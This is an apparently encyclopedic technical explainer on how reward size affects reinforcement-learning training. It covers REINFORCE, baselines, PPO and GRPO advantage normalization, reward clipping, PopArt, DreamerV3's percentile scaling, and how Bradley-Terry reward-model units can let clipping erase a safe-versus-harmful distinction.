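# Reward size in reinforcement-learning training: scaling, advantage normalization and whether a policy can learn that stakes matter

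## How a reward becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, the training process assigns the action a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes actions with high rewards more likely. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and it is now a standard stage in training language models such as ChatGPT.

The reward is a number, and training uses arithmetic to turn it into changes in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its behaviour. Whether a reward of 10 changes the model ten times as much as a reward of 1 depends on that arithmetic, as does whether a model trained on large rewards learns that a lot is at stake.

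### Policy, reward and update

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many implementations instead treat the whole answer as one action. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, a second network called a reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters slightly. For mathematics or code, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model. The loop repeats, often for thousands of batches or more.

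The movement has the same form across a whole family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number used to grade the action. A positive $\Psi$ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and doubling $\Psi$ doubles the length of the step. The size of a reward enters this formula only through $\Psi$.

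The oldest rule of this kind still in wide use is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it by the update

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

for each parameter $w$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the general step length, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a number called the baseline, and $e$, the "characteristic eligibility", is the gradient term from the formula above. Williams proved that, if all parameters share one learning rate, the average of these updates is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. Any single update may point the wrong way, since it rests on one random action and its score. On average the rule climbs.

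### Baseline and advantage

The theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so a parameter change that raises some must lower others by the same total. The eligibility, averaged over the actions the policy might take, is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a baseline that is the same for every action still gives an average of zero. The baseline thus leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the variance, meaning how widely single updates scatter around that average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating a baseline as a penalty or an extra reward.

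The most useful baseline is the reward that the policy can expect in the situation. Textbooks write $V(s)$ for the expected total reward from situation $s$ onward and $Q(s,a)$ for the same quantity once the policy has taken action $a$. The difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage is positive when an action turned out better than the policy's typical action in that situation and negative when it turned out worse. When the advantage is near zero, the action was about average and the policy needs almost no change.

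A large reward has no average effect on the policy if it was fully expected. Suppose every answer the policy might give to a prompt earns 100. With a baseline of 100, the advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. With no baseline, each sampled answer produces a large update, but the updates toward different answers cancel on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. An answer that earns 5 where the policy usually earns 1 has an advantage of 4 and moves the policy more than the 100 did. As the policy improves during training, its expected reward rises, so a score that once produced a large positive advantage later produces a small one.

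### One update by hand

The smallest learner that Williams analysed has two actions, A and B, and can have just one parameter, $w$. The policy takes A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and B otherwise, so the two actions are equally likely when $w = 0$. The eligibility is $1-p$ after A and $-p$ after B.

Suppose action A has a reward of 3 and action B has a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the baseline is 2, which is the expected reward when both actions are equally likely. If the policy takes A, the advantage is $3 - 2 = 1$, the eligibility is 0.5, and the update is $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If it takes B, the advantage is $-1$ and the eligibility is $-0.5$, so the update is again $+0.05$. In both cases, the policy becomes more likely to take A.

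Now multiply every reward by 10. The expected reward rises to 20, the baseline with it, and plain gradient ascent gives this:

| | Rewards 3 and 1 | Rewards 30 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 20 |
| Advantage of A | +1 | +10 |
| Change in $w$ | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Probability of A after the update | 51.2% | 62.2% |

Under the simplest rule, then, multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies the step by 10. The increase in probability is slightly less than ten times as large, because the curve that turns $w$ into a probability flattens away from the middle. The larger reward has the same effect as a learning rate ten times as large, so dividing $\alpha$ by 10 makes the second run match the first at every draw.

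Averaging over both actions gives the expected update in general:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The baseline cancels out, and the average step depends only on the gap between the rewards, so payoffs of 103 and 101 produce the same average step as 3 and 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how undecided the policy is, and it matters as much as the gap. If the policy already takes A 99% of the time, even rewards of 30 and 10 produce an average step of only about 0.02, less than half of what rewards of 3 and 1 produced at even odds.

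Without a baseline, the average update in the original example is still 0.05, but the individual updates are $+0.15$ after A and $-0.05$ after B. Half of the early draws therefore push the policy toward B, the worse action.

### Where PPO and GRPO find the baseline

The expected reward is unknown in real training, unlike in the example. The two algorithms that come up most often in work on language models differ mainly in how they estimate it.

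Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages using a critic, a network trained by squared error to predict the reward still to come. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), each round starts by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for every step and makes several passes of gradient ascent over the collected data. Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing each action's probability. For language models, as Lambert explains, the critic is usually another copy of the model, and it makes a prediction at every token. Different tokens of one answer can therefore receive different advantages.

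A learned baseline can be out of date. If the rewards in the two-action example jumped from 3 and 1 to 30 and 10 mid-run, a critic that still predicted 2 would produce updates of $+1.4$ after A and $-0.4$ after B. The average update is 0.5, the same as with a correct baseline, but individual updates vary far more until the critic learns the new rewards.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, has no critic. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The original version divides the difference between each answer's reward and this baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which greatly changes how reward size affects training. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

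The group average technically breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because it includes each answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group average is equivalent to subtracting the average of the other answers and then multiplying by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The average of the other answers is a valid baseline, so the only effect is the scaling. With eight answers the factor is 7/8, a small change that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

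GRPO compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, earning 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 1,000 points would not change this, because the eight rewards would still be equal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to formal theorem proving, notes that such a group contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty, a separate term that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. Its training code therefore collects samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full.

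These groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ attempts succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, this happens in about two out of three groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and estimated that it happens in 44% of groups.

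When rewards within a group differ, their relative sizes still affect training. *DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with online rejection sampling, a simpler method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO reinforces better-scored answers more strongly and penalizes worse-scored ones more strongly. In the paper's test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed the simpler method on two benchmarks. But because GRPO also penalizes wrong answers instead of ignoring them, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from varying the strength of the updates.

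### Three things "reward size" can mean

The question "does reward size matter?" runs together three questions with different answers.

Overall scale is a common multiplier on every reward in a training run. If the only rewards in a run are 3 and 1, changing them to 30 and 10 multiplies the overall scale by ten. Under plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten.

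Between-task scale is how large the reward differences on one prompt or task are compared with those on another. Suppose a run mixes arithmetic problems worth 1 point each with database commands worth 10. Under plain gradient ascent, an equally surprising success on a database command moves the shared parameters ten times as far. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because it scales both updates equally. If the policy has enough capacity to handle every prompt separately, the best behaviour on each stays the same, and the weighting affects only what the policy learns fastest. If the policy has to compromise between prompts, the weighting also affects which behaviour is best. For example, suppose a policy cannot tell two equally frequent prompts apart, and action A is better by 1 point on the first while action B is better by 1 point on the second. The policy then has no reason to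 prefer either action, but if the rewards on the second prompt are multiplied by 10, B has the higher average reward.

Outcome ratio is the relative size of reward differences among outcomes of the same task. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-1$, and "I don't know" scores 0. A policy that is right with probability $q$ gains on average by answering when $q - (1-q) > 0$, or when $q$ exceeds one half. If a wrong answer instead scores $-10$, the condition becomes $q - 10(1-q) > 0$, and the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Multiplying all the rewards by 10, so that a correct answer scores 10 and an error scores $-100$, leaves the threshold at 91%. Changing the outcome ratio therefore alters which behaviour is best, even on a single prompt with unlimited training, and changing the overall scale cannot have that effect.

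### What rescaling leaves fixed, and what it does not

For overall scale there is a classical result: multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, already treat it as familiar from utility theory and go on to ask which *other* changes are safe. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), a paper on learning from demonstrations, sketches a short proof. The value of an action under optimal play satisfies

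$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the value of the best next action $b$ over the situations $s'$ that may follow. Replace $R$ by $cR$ with $c > 0$, and $cQ$ solves the new equation, since $c$ factors out of every term. The action with the highest $Q$ also has the highest $cQ$.

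The same proof sketch covers adding a constant to every reward, but if an episode can end early, adding a positive constant at each step rewards making the episode longer. Scaling is guaranteed to preserve the optimum only when reward is the whole objective. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states this invariance for ordinary optimal control. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices spread out) adds a term that does not grow with the rewards, so the optimum can shift.

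Decision theory has a parallel in the expected-utility maximizer, which assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard theorem that if preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is unique only up to positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences unchanged. In the ice cream example from LessWrong's *utility function* page, none, vanilla and chocolate have utilities 0, 1 and 1.6. Doubling these and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 8.2. In both versions the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from none to vanilla, and that proportion is the only information the utilities contain. Without something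 to compare them to, whether an agent's utilities are large depends only on the choice of units.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the link between the two fields exact. They treat the total reward of a course of events as its utility and ask how much of the reward function can be inferred from preferences among gambles. The preferences do not determine some of its properties, including its overall scale. They also observe that a ranking of outcomes is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. In the abstention example, a correct answer ranks above "I don't know", which ranks above a wrong answer, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 10, but the best policy depends on the size of the penalty.

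All of this concerns which policy is best, but a training run takes a finite number of noisy steps from some starting point, and it may stop well short of the best policy or settle somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms are not guaranteed to reach a global optimum, so they suggest preserving the whole ordering of policies, not just which one is best. Scaling the reward does this because it multiplies every policy's expected reward by the same factor, but preserving the ordering does not determine where a run ends up.

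The two-action learner shows why. Williams observed that if rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, this learner follows a kind of biased random walk, with some chance of settling permanently on the worse action. Consider a policy that starts at even odds, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, and draws B five times in a row. With rewards of 3 and 1, the probability of this is about 4%, and the policy still takes A 44% of the time afterwards. With rewards of 30 and 10, each draw of B makes the next more likely, so the probability rises to about 13%, and the policy then takes A only 17% of the time, although the optimal policy is the same in both runs. In this toy case, a baseline anywhere between the two rewards prevents the policy from settling on B, because every draw then moves it toward A, and the factor of 10 only speeds up that movement.

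Long steps cause more problems in large networks. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated unrestricted updates on the same data often damaged the policy. In their tests on seven simulated robot tasks, the unrestricted version scored worse on average than a random policy.

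## Check how rewards are rescaled before advantages are computed

A learning rate that suits rewards of 1 can produce destructive updates when rewards reach 1,000. Most training code therefore rescales the rewards, or the totals that the critic learns to predict, before it computes advantages. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO code contains several such adjustments that the original PPO paper barely describes or leaves out, so readers often have to check the code.

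### Clipping to the range −1 to 1

Atari games score on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth up to 1,600. DQN, a program that learned to play such games, had to cope with all of them using one learning rate. In the first version, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes, the training code replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Later versions clip instead:

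$$r' = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

The result is the same for whole-number scores. Clipping limits the size of the errors from which the network learns, so one learning rate can work for every game. The 2013 paper already noted the drawback that the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

Clipping discards the outcome ratio as well as the scale. In the abstention example, scoring an error at −10 meant the policy should answer only when at least 91% sure. Clipping turns the −10 into −1, which lowers the threshold to 50%. An agent with clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. This works well in many Atari games, which give points steadily for good play, but Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve.

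### PopArt, and how play changed without clipping

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, wanted to train on the true scores. They first measured what happens if clipping is simply switched off. The typical size of the gradient then varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so any single learning rate was far too large for some games and far too small for others.

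Their remedy, PopArt, leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the totals that the network learns to predict. The network's last layer computes $n(s) = w \cdot h(s) + b$, where $h(s)$ is the output of the layers below, and the prediction in original units is $\sigma n(s) + \mu$. Training moves $n(s)$ toward the normalized target $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$, where $Y$ is the estimated total reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ follow the mean and spread of recent targets:

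$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2$$

Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone would shift every prediction the network makes, so PopArt corrects the last layer at the same moment:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}\,b + \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

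Suppose $\mu$ goes from 0 to 50 and $\sigma$ from 1 to 100. If the network predicted 2 for a situation, its normalized output is now $(2-50)/100 = -0.48$, which converts back to $100 \times (-0.48) + 50 = 2$. Large and small scores stay in the same ratio, but their overall scale no longer determines how much the network changes.

With PopArt, gradient sizes varied between games by less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four under clipping. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. Play changed more than these averages suggest. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made a ghost worth no more than a pellet, whereas the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points and opens the next level, while the clipped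 agent ignored it and shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's safer strategy scored more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues explain this partly by discounting, since both agents considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

PopArt can also remove differences in reward scale between tasks, if each task has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games at once. With unclipped rewards, the agent's median performance was 101% of a human's, while a baseline without adaptive normalization stayed close to 0%. With clipped rewards, the figures were 110% and barely 60%. A shared network evidently needs this kind of normalization when the games' scores differ by factors of thousands, but the normalization also prevents a game from having more influence on the network's learning because its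 rewards are larger.

After PopArt, target compression became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari scores, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It passes the critic's targets through a function that shrinks large values more than small ones, such as symlog, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$. Compression keeps the order of sure outcomes but can change which option an agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain, because a critic that learns compressed returns by squared error predicts their average. A sure return of 10 compresses to 2.40, while an even chance of 0 or 30 averages only 1.72 after compression, although its expected return is 15. An agent that picks the higher prediction takes the sure 10, so compression has made it cautious about large amounts even though the reward itself doesn't favor caution.

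### Division by a running standard deviation

Code for PPO commonly divides each reward by the spread of a discounted running total. Engstrom and colleagues give the procedure:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r'_t = \frac{r_t}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_t)}$$

The code does not subtract the mean. Doing so could change the best policy when episodes end early, as the previous section explained.

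If every reward in a run is ten times larger, the standard deviation is also ten times larger, so the scaled rewards don't change and the overall scale is lost. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the outcome ratio. It also preserves the between-task scale, as long as one running statistic covers all tasks.

The same code then usually clips the result to a range such as −10 to 10. Suppose an ordinary success gives a reward of 1, a rare accident gives a reward of −100, and the standard deviation has settled at 2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.5 and −50, so the penalty is still 100 times the size of the reward. Clipping then turns the −50 into −10, and the policy is trained on a penalty only 20 times the size of the reward.

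### DreamerV3's floor

Dividing by a standard deviation goes wrong when rewards are rare. If one episode in a thousand earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, the standard deviation of the returns is about 0.03, so division turns the 1 into roughly 32. Division would also turn a reward of 0.01 into roughly 32, and it magnifies the critic's random errors by the same factor as the reward.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, avoids this. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced it, takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch and smooths it over time. With the decay rate of 0.99 that *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists among the agent's settings, the rule is:

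$$S \leftarrow 0.99\,S + 0.01\,\big(P_{95}(R) - P_{5}(R)\big), \qquad R' = \frac{R}{\max(1, S)}$$

After rescaling, returns that spanned 1,000 points and returns that spanned 10 both span about 1. Returns that spanned 0.1 still span 0.1, because the divisor never falls below 1.

Unlike the other methods of division, the floor gives the reward an absolute unit. Suppose an agent's returns vary by 5 cents. If the designer records them in dollars, their range is 0.05, and the division leaves it unchanged. If the designer records them in cents, their range is 5, and the division reduces it to 1, which is still twenty times the range in dollars. The unit is meant to let one fixed weight on the entropy bonus work in every domain, and a designer who ignores it can make the rewards too small to compete with that bonus.

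Rare disasters also affect a percentile range less than a standard deviation. If 99% of returns lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining 1% are −100, the standard deviation is about 10, so dividing by it shrinks the disaster to −10 and ordinary differences to a tenth of their size. The percentile range excludes the disasters and stays near 1, so dividing by it leaves all returns, including the −100, close to their original size.

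*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies the rule to PPO. It divides the advantages by the percentile range when that range is above 1, but leaves the critic's targets unscaled.

### Why the critic is sensitive to scale

The earlier rescaling steps still matter in the many PPO implementations that normalize advantages later. The critic has to learn the returns at whatever scale they have, and an inaccurate critic distorts the advantages before they are normalized.

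In this example, two situations each have a better and a worse action. The returns are 1,010 and 1,000 in the first situation, and 510 and 500 in the second. A critic usually starts with predictions near zero. The table gives the advantages after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

| | First, better | First, worse | Second, better | Second, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
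| Return | 1,010 | 1,000 | 510 | 500 |
| Critic still predicts 0 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Critic predicts 1,005 and 505 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With the untrained critic, the policy receives a strong push toward both actions in the first situation and away from both in the second. The difference between a good and a bad action is 0.04 instead of 2. The pushes unrelated to the choice of action cancel on average, but they add noise to individual updates.

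How long the critic stays wrong depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, large targets make training unstable. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that doubling the targets therefore quadruples these updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps its steps a similar size whatever the error, so the critic needs many more steps to reach predictions of 1,000 than predictions of 10. Very small returns are also a problem. Schaul and colleagues put the random output of a newly initialized value network at around 0.01, which would obscure returns of 0.001.

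In the game Skiing, where every step brings a large negative reward, Schaul and colleagues found that a network whose predictions started near zero could take 500 million frames to get its average prediction right. Starting the predictions at the average return removed the delay, and the agent passed human performance after 2 billion frames.

In their main experiment, they trained on 57 Atari games and divided the critic's errors by a factor computed from the rewards and returns seen so far. For an agent with one value output, this made no meaningful difference, which they attributed mainly to Adam already compensating for the scale. When they gave the network ten value outputs, five for clipped rewards and five for unclipped, each with a different discount rate within its group, the rescaling brought a large improvement. An optimizer can adjust for one overall scale, but when several quantities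 share a network, the largest errors dominate the updates to the shared layers, and adjusting the total step does not change their share. The same can happen when a policy and its critic share layers.

Rescaling that adapts quickly can be disrupted by a single extreme reward. The score counter in Asterix resets when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's short-term statistics jumped at each reset, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Statistics computed over the whole of training stayed stable.

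### What the ablations found

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied all rewards by various constants while training simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic and adjusts the policy to raise the critic's prediction. The effects were large but inconsistent. In one running task, agents failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and adding layer normalization (which standardizes the signals inside the network) also changed how the multiplier affected learning.

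Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO agents on two simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four code-level steps, including reward scaling based on running statistics, and chose the best learning rate for each combination. The highest scores required reward scaling, a particular network initialization and a falling learning rate. In a better-known comparison, they also removed all the extra steps at once. The average score on the Walker2d robot fell from 3,292 to 2,735, but that drop reflects the combined effect of those steps, not the effect of reward scaling alone.

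Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced the running statistic with a fixed multiplier and got the same performance. Either kind of scaling more than doubled the average reward on three of the robot tasks. The benefit therefore came from having rewards of a suitable size rather than from constant readjustment. Hsu and colleagues suspected, but did not establish, that rewards have to match the scale of the critic's initial predictions. Their settings may have made the problem worse, since the critic's learning rate was a fifteenth of the policy's.

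Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO on scores from a reward model. Training went much the same way with or without running scaling of the rewards, a result they contrasted with that of Engstrom and colleagues. Training was more stable when they normalized the rewards and then clipped them tightly, or when they penalized drift from the original model.

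The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the raw rewards in the robot tasks were further from a workable size than the reward model's scores. The robot tasks give rewards in whatever units their designers chose, and Henderson and colleagues mention one where rewards reach the millions. A reward model's scores usually differ by only a few units because of how it is trained, so scaling had little to correct. A weaker explanation is that Zheng and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which gave it roughly the right units. It is weaker because they got similar results with a critic whose output layer was randomly initialized.

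Adkins, Bowling and White examined the claim that normalization makes PPO easier to tune in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They ran PPO and six variants on five simulated robots, trying 625 combinations of settings with 200 runs of each. For each variant, they compared the average score when settings were tuned separately for each robot with the average score when the best single combination was used for all five. A large difference means that the algorithm needs retuning for every task. All three ways of normalizing advantages, including DreamerV3's with its floor, raised the scores with per-robot tuning but also increased the need for retuning. Compressing the critic's targets with symlog lowered the scores, but they caution that rewards on these five robots may not vary enough for compression to help. They turned off running reward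 scaling in every run, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 2020 results.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this more directly. It multiplied the rewards in Catch, a very simple game, by 0.001, 1 and 1,000, and trained A2C, an actor-critic method, with and without PopArt. The table gives average scores over 12 runs.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
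|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Multiplying the rewards in Catch by 1,000 made plain A2C fail, and adding PopArt fully restored its performance. When the rewards were divided by 1,000, A2C played about as badly as chance with or without PopArt. One plausible reason is that PopArt normalizes the critic's targets but converts its predictions back to the original units. If the policy learns from those predictions, its advantages are still a thousandth of their normal size. The optimal policy is the same at all three reward scales, but whether the agent found it depended on the scale.

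### What a reward model's units mean

A game's score at least has a definition. When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, it is less obvious what one unit is. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a number $r$, using the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at

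$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

The gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. It is 0 when raters split evenly, 2.2 when 90% prefer the first answer and 4.6 when 99% do.

The size of the gap therefore measures how strongly raters agree. Suppose one prompt asks for a cake recipe, and 99% of raters prefer an answer laid out as a neat list to one written as a single paragraph. Another prompt asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. One answer is correct and the other gives a dose that would damage the liver, but the raters are not doctors, and only 60% prefer the correct one. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly has a gap of 4.6 between the recipe answers and 0.4 between the dose answers. If the policy is equally likely to write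 either answer in each pair, plain gradient ascent pushes it more than eleven times as hard toward the neat recipe as toward the safe dose.

Raters can agree because the stakes are high, for instance when an answer is so plainly dangerous that everyone rejects it, but nothing in the training ensures that they agree more when more is at stake. Expected-utility theory measures how much outcomes matter through choices between gambles, and raters who only compare two finished answers never make such choices. The Bradley-Terry model instead sets the scale of rewards by how inconsistently raters choose. When raters all prefer the same answer, no finite gap between the two answers' rewards fits the data perfectly, and further training keeps widening the gap. Part of a large gap may therefore reflect only how long the reward model trained.

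*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the learned reward's scale as arbitrary and normalized the reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, noting that changing the learning rate and entropy bonus would have had the same effect. The Bradley-Terry formula does set a scale, but that scale reflects how much raters disagree, so changing it loses no information relevant to the task.

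The level of the scores is even less meaningful, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer about painkillers leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This becomes a problem when the training code normalizes rewards from different prompts together and then clips them. Zheng and colleagues tested such a scheme, with limits as tight as ±0.3. Suppose the reward model happens to score the four answers as follows:

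| | Raw reward | Normalized | Clipped to ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, neat list | 7.0 | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Recipe, one paragraph | 2.4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Dose, safe | −1.0 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Dose, harmful | −1.4 | −0.93 | −0.30 |

Normalization alone keeps the gaps between rewards in proportion. Clipping then gives the safe and harmful doses the same reward, so the reward can't train the policy to choose the safe one over the harmful one. If the reward model had scored both painkiller answers 6 points higher, it would have fit the raters' choices equally well, but the answers would have normalized to 0.15 and −0.09, and clipping would have left the difference between them intact.

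## Check which rewards are compared when advantages are normalized

After subtracting a baseline, the training code usually divides the advantages by a standard deviation. It may compute that standard deviation from eight answers to one prompt or from hundreds of answers to many prompts. This choice determines whether a task with large rewards still influences the policy more than a task with small ones.

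### Four formulas

PPO code usually normalizes over a minibatch, the part of the collected data that one gradient step uses. Write $a_i$ for the advantage of action $i$ according to the critic, and $B$ for the minibatch:

$$A_i = \frac{a_i - \operatorname{mean}_B(a)}{\operatorname{std}_B(a)}$$

Some methods without a critic apply the same formula directly to the rewards of a whole batch.

GRPO normalizes over one prompt's group instead. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards in a group, then

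$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Mean-centering alone leaves out the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, computes advantages this way. RLOO subtracts the average of the *other* answers, which gives the same advantages apart from the constant factor given earlier.

The last formula subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch:

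$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\operatorname{std}_B(r)}$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques for language models, recommend this combination.

### What each formula preserves

Multiplying every reward in a run by a positive constant $c$ also multiplies the means and standard deviations by $c$, so the constant cancels in the three formulas that divide by a standard deviation (in PPO's case, once the critic has learned the new scale). With mean-centering alone, every advantage becomes $c$ times as large. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, randomly ignores some grading criteria during training. On average, this shrinks the differences between rewards by a constant factor, which GRPO's division removes.

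Training code often adds a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The cancellation therefore fails if the rewards in a group differ by only about that much.

The formulas differ most in how they handle differences in reward scale between tasks. Suppose a batch contains four answers to an arithmetic problem worth 1 point and four answers to a database task worth 10, and half the answers to each are correct. The table shows the advantage of a correct answer, assuming an accurate critic for PPO.

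| | Arithmetic, worth 1 | Database, worth 10 | Effect of multiplying all rewards by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, minibatch | +0.14 | +1.41 | none |
| GRPO, group | +1 | +1 | none |
| Mean-centering | +0.5 | +5 | both 100 times larger |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | +0.12 | +1.19 | none |

Under GRPO, the database task has no more influence than the arithmetic problem. To make the database task count for more, a designer has to sample it more often or multiply its advantages after the division. The other three formulas preserve the 10-to-1 ratio.

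Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation preserves that ratio, but raising one task's rewards then mainly shrinks the updates from the other tasks. If the database task were worth 100 points instead of 10, the PPO advantage of a correct database answer would still be 1.41, but the advantage of a correct arithmetic answer would fall from 0.14 to 0.014.

All four formulas preserve the outcome ratio within a single group. Each formula subtracts one number from every reward in the group and divides every result by a second number, so a reward difference that was ten times as large as another remains ten times as large.

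However, GRPO can lose the outcome ratio when advantages are averaged over many groups, because each group has its own divisor. This is clearest in a group of two, where the advantages are always $+1$ and $-1$ unless the rewards are equal. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the advantages then show only which reward was larger, not by how much.

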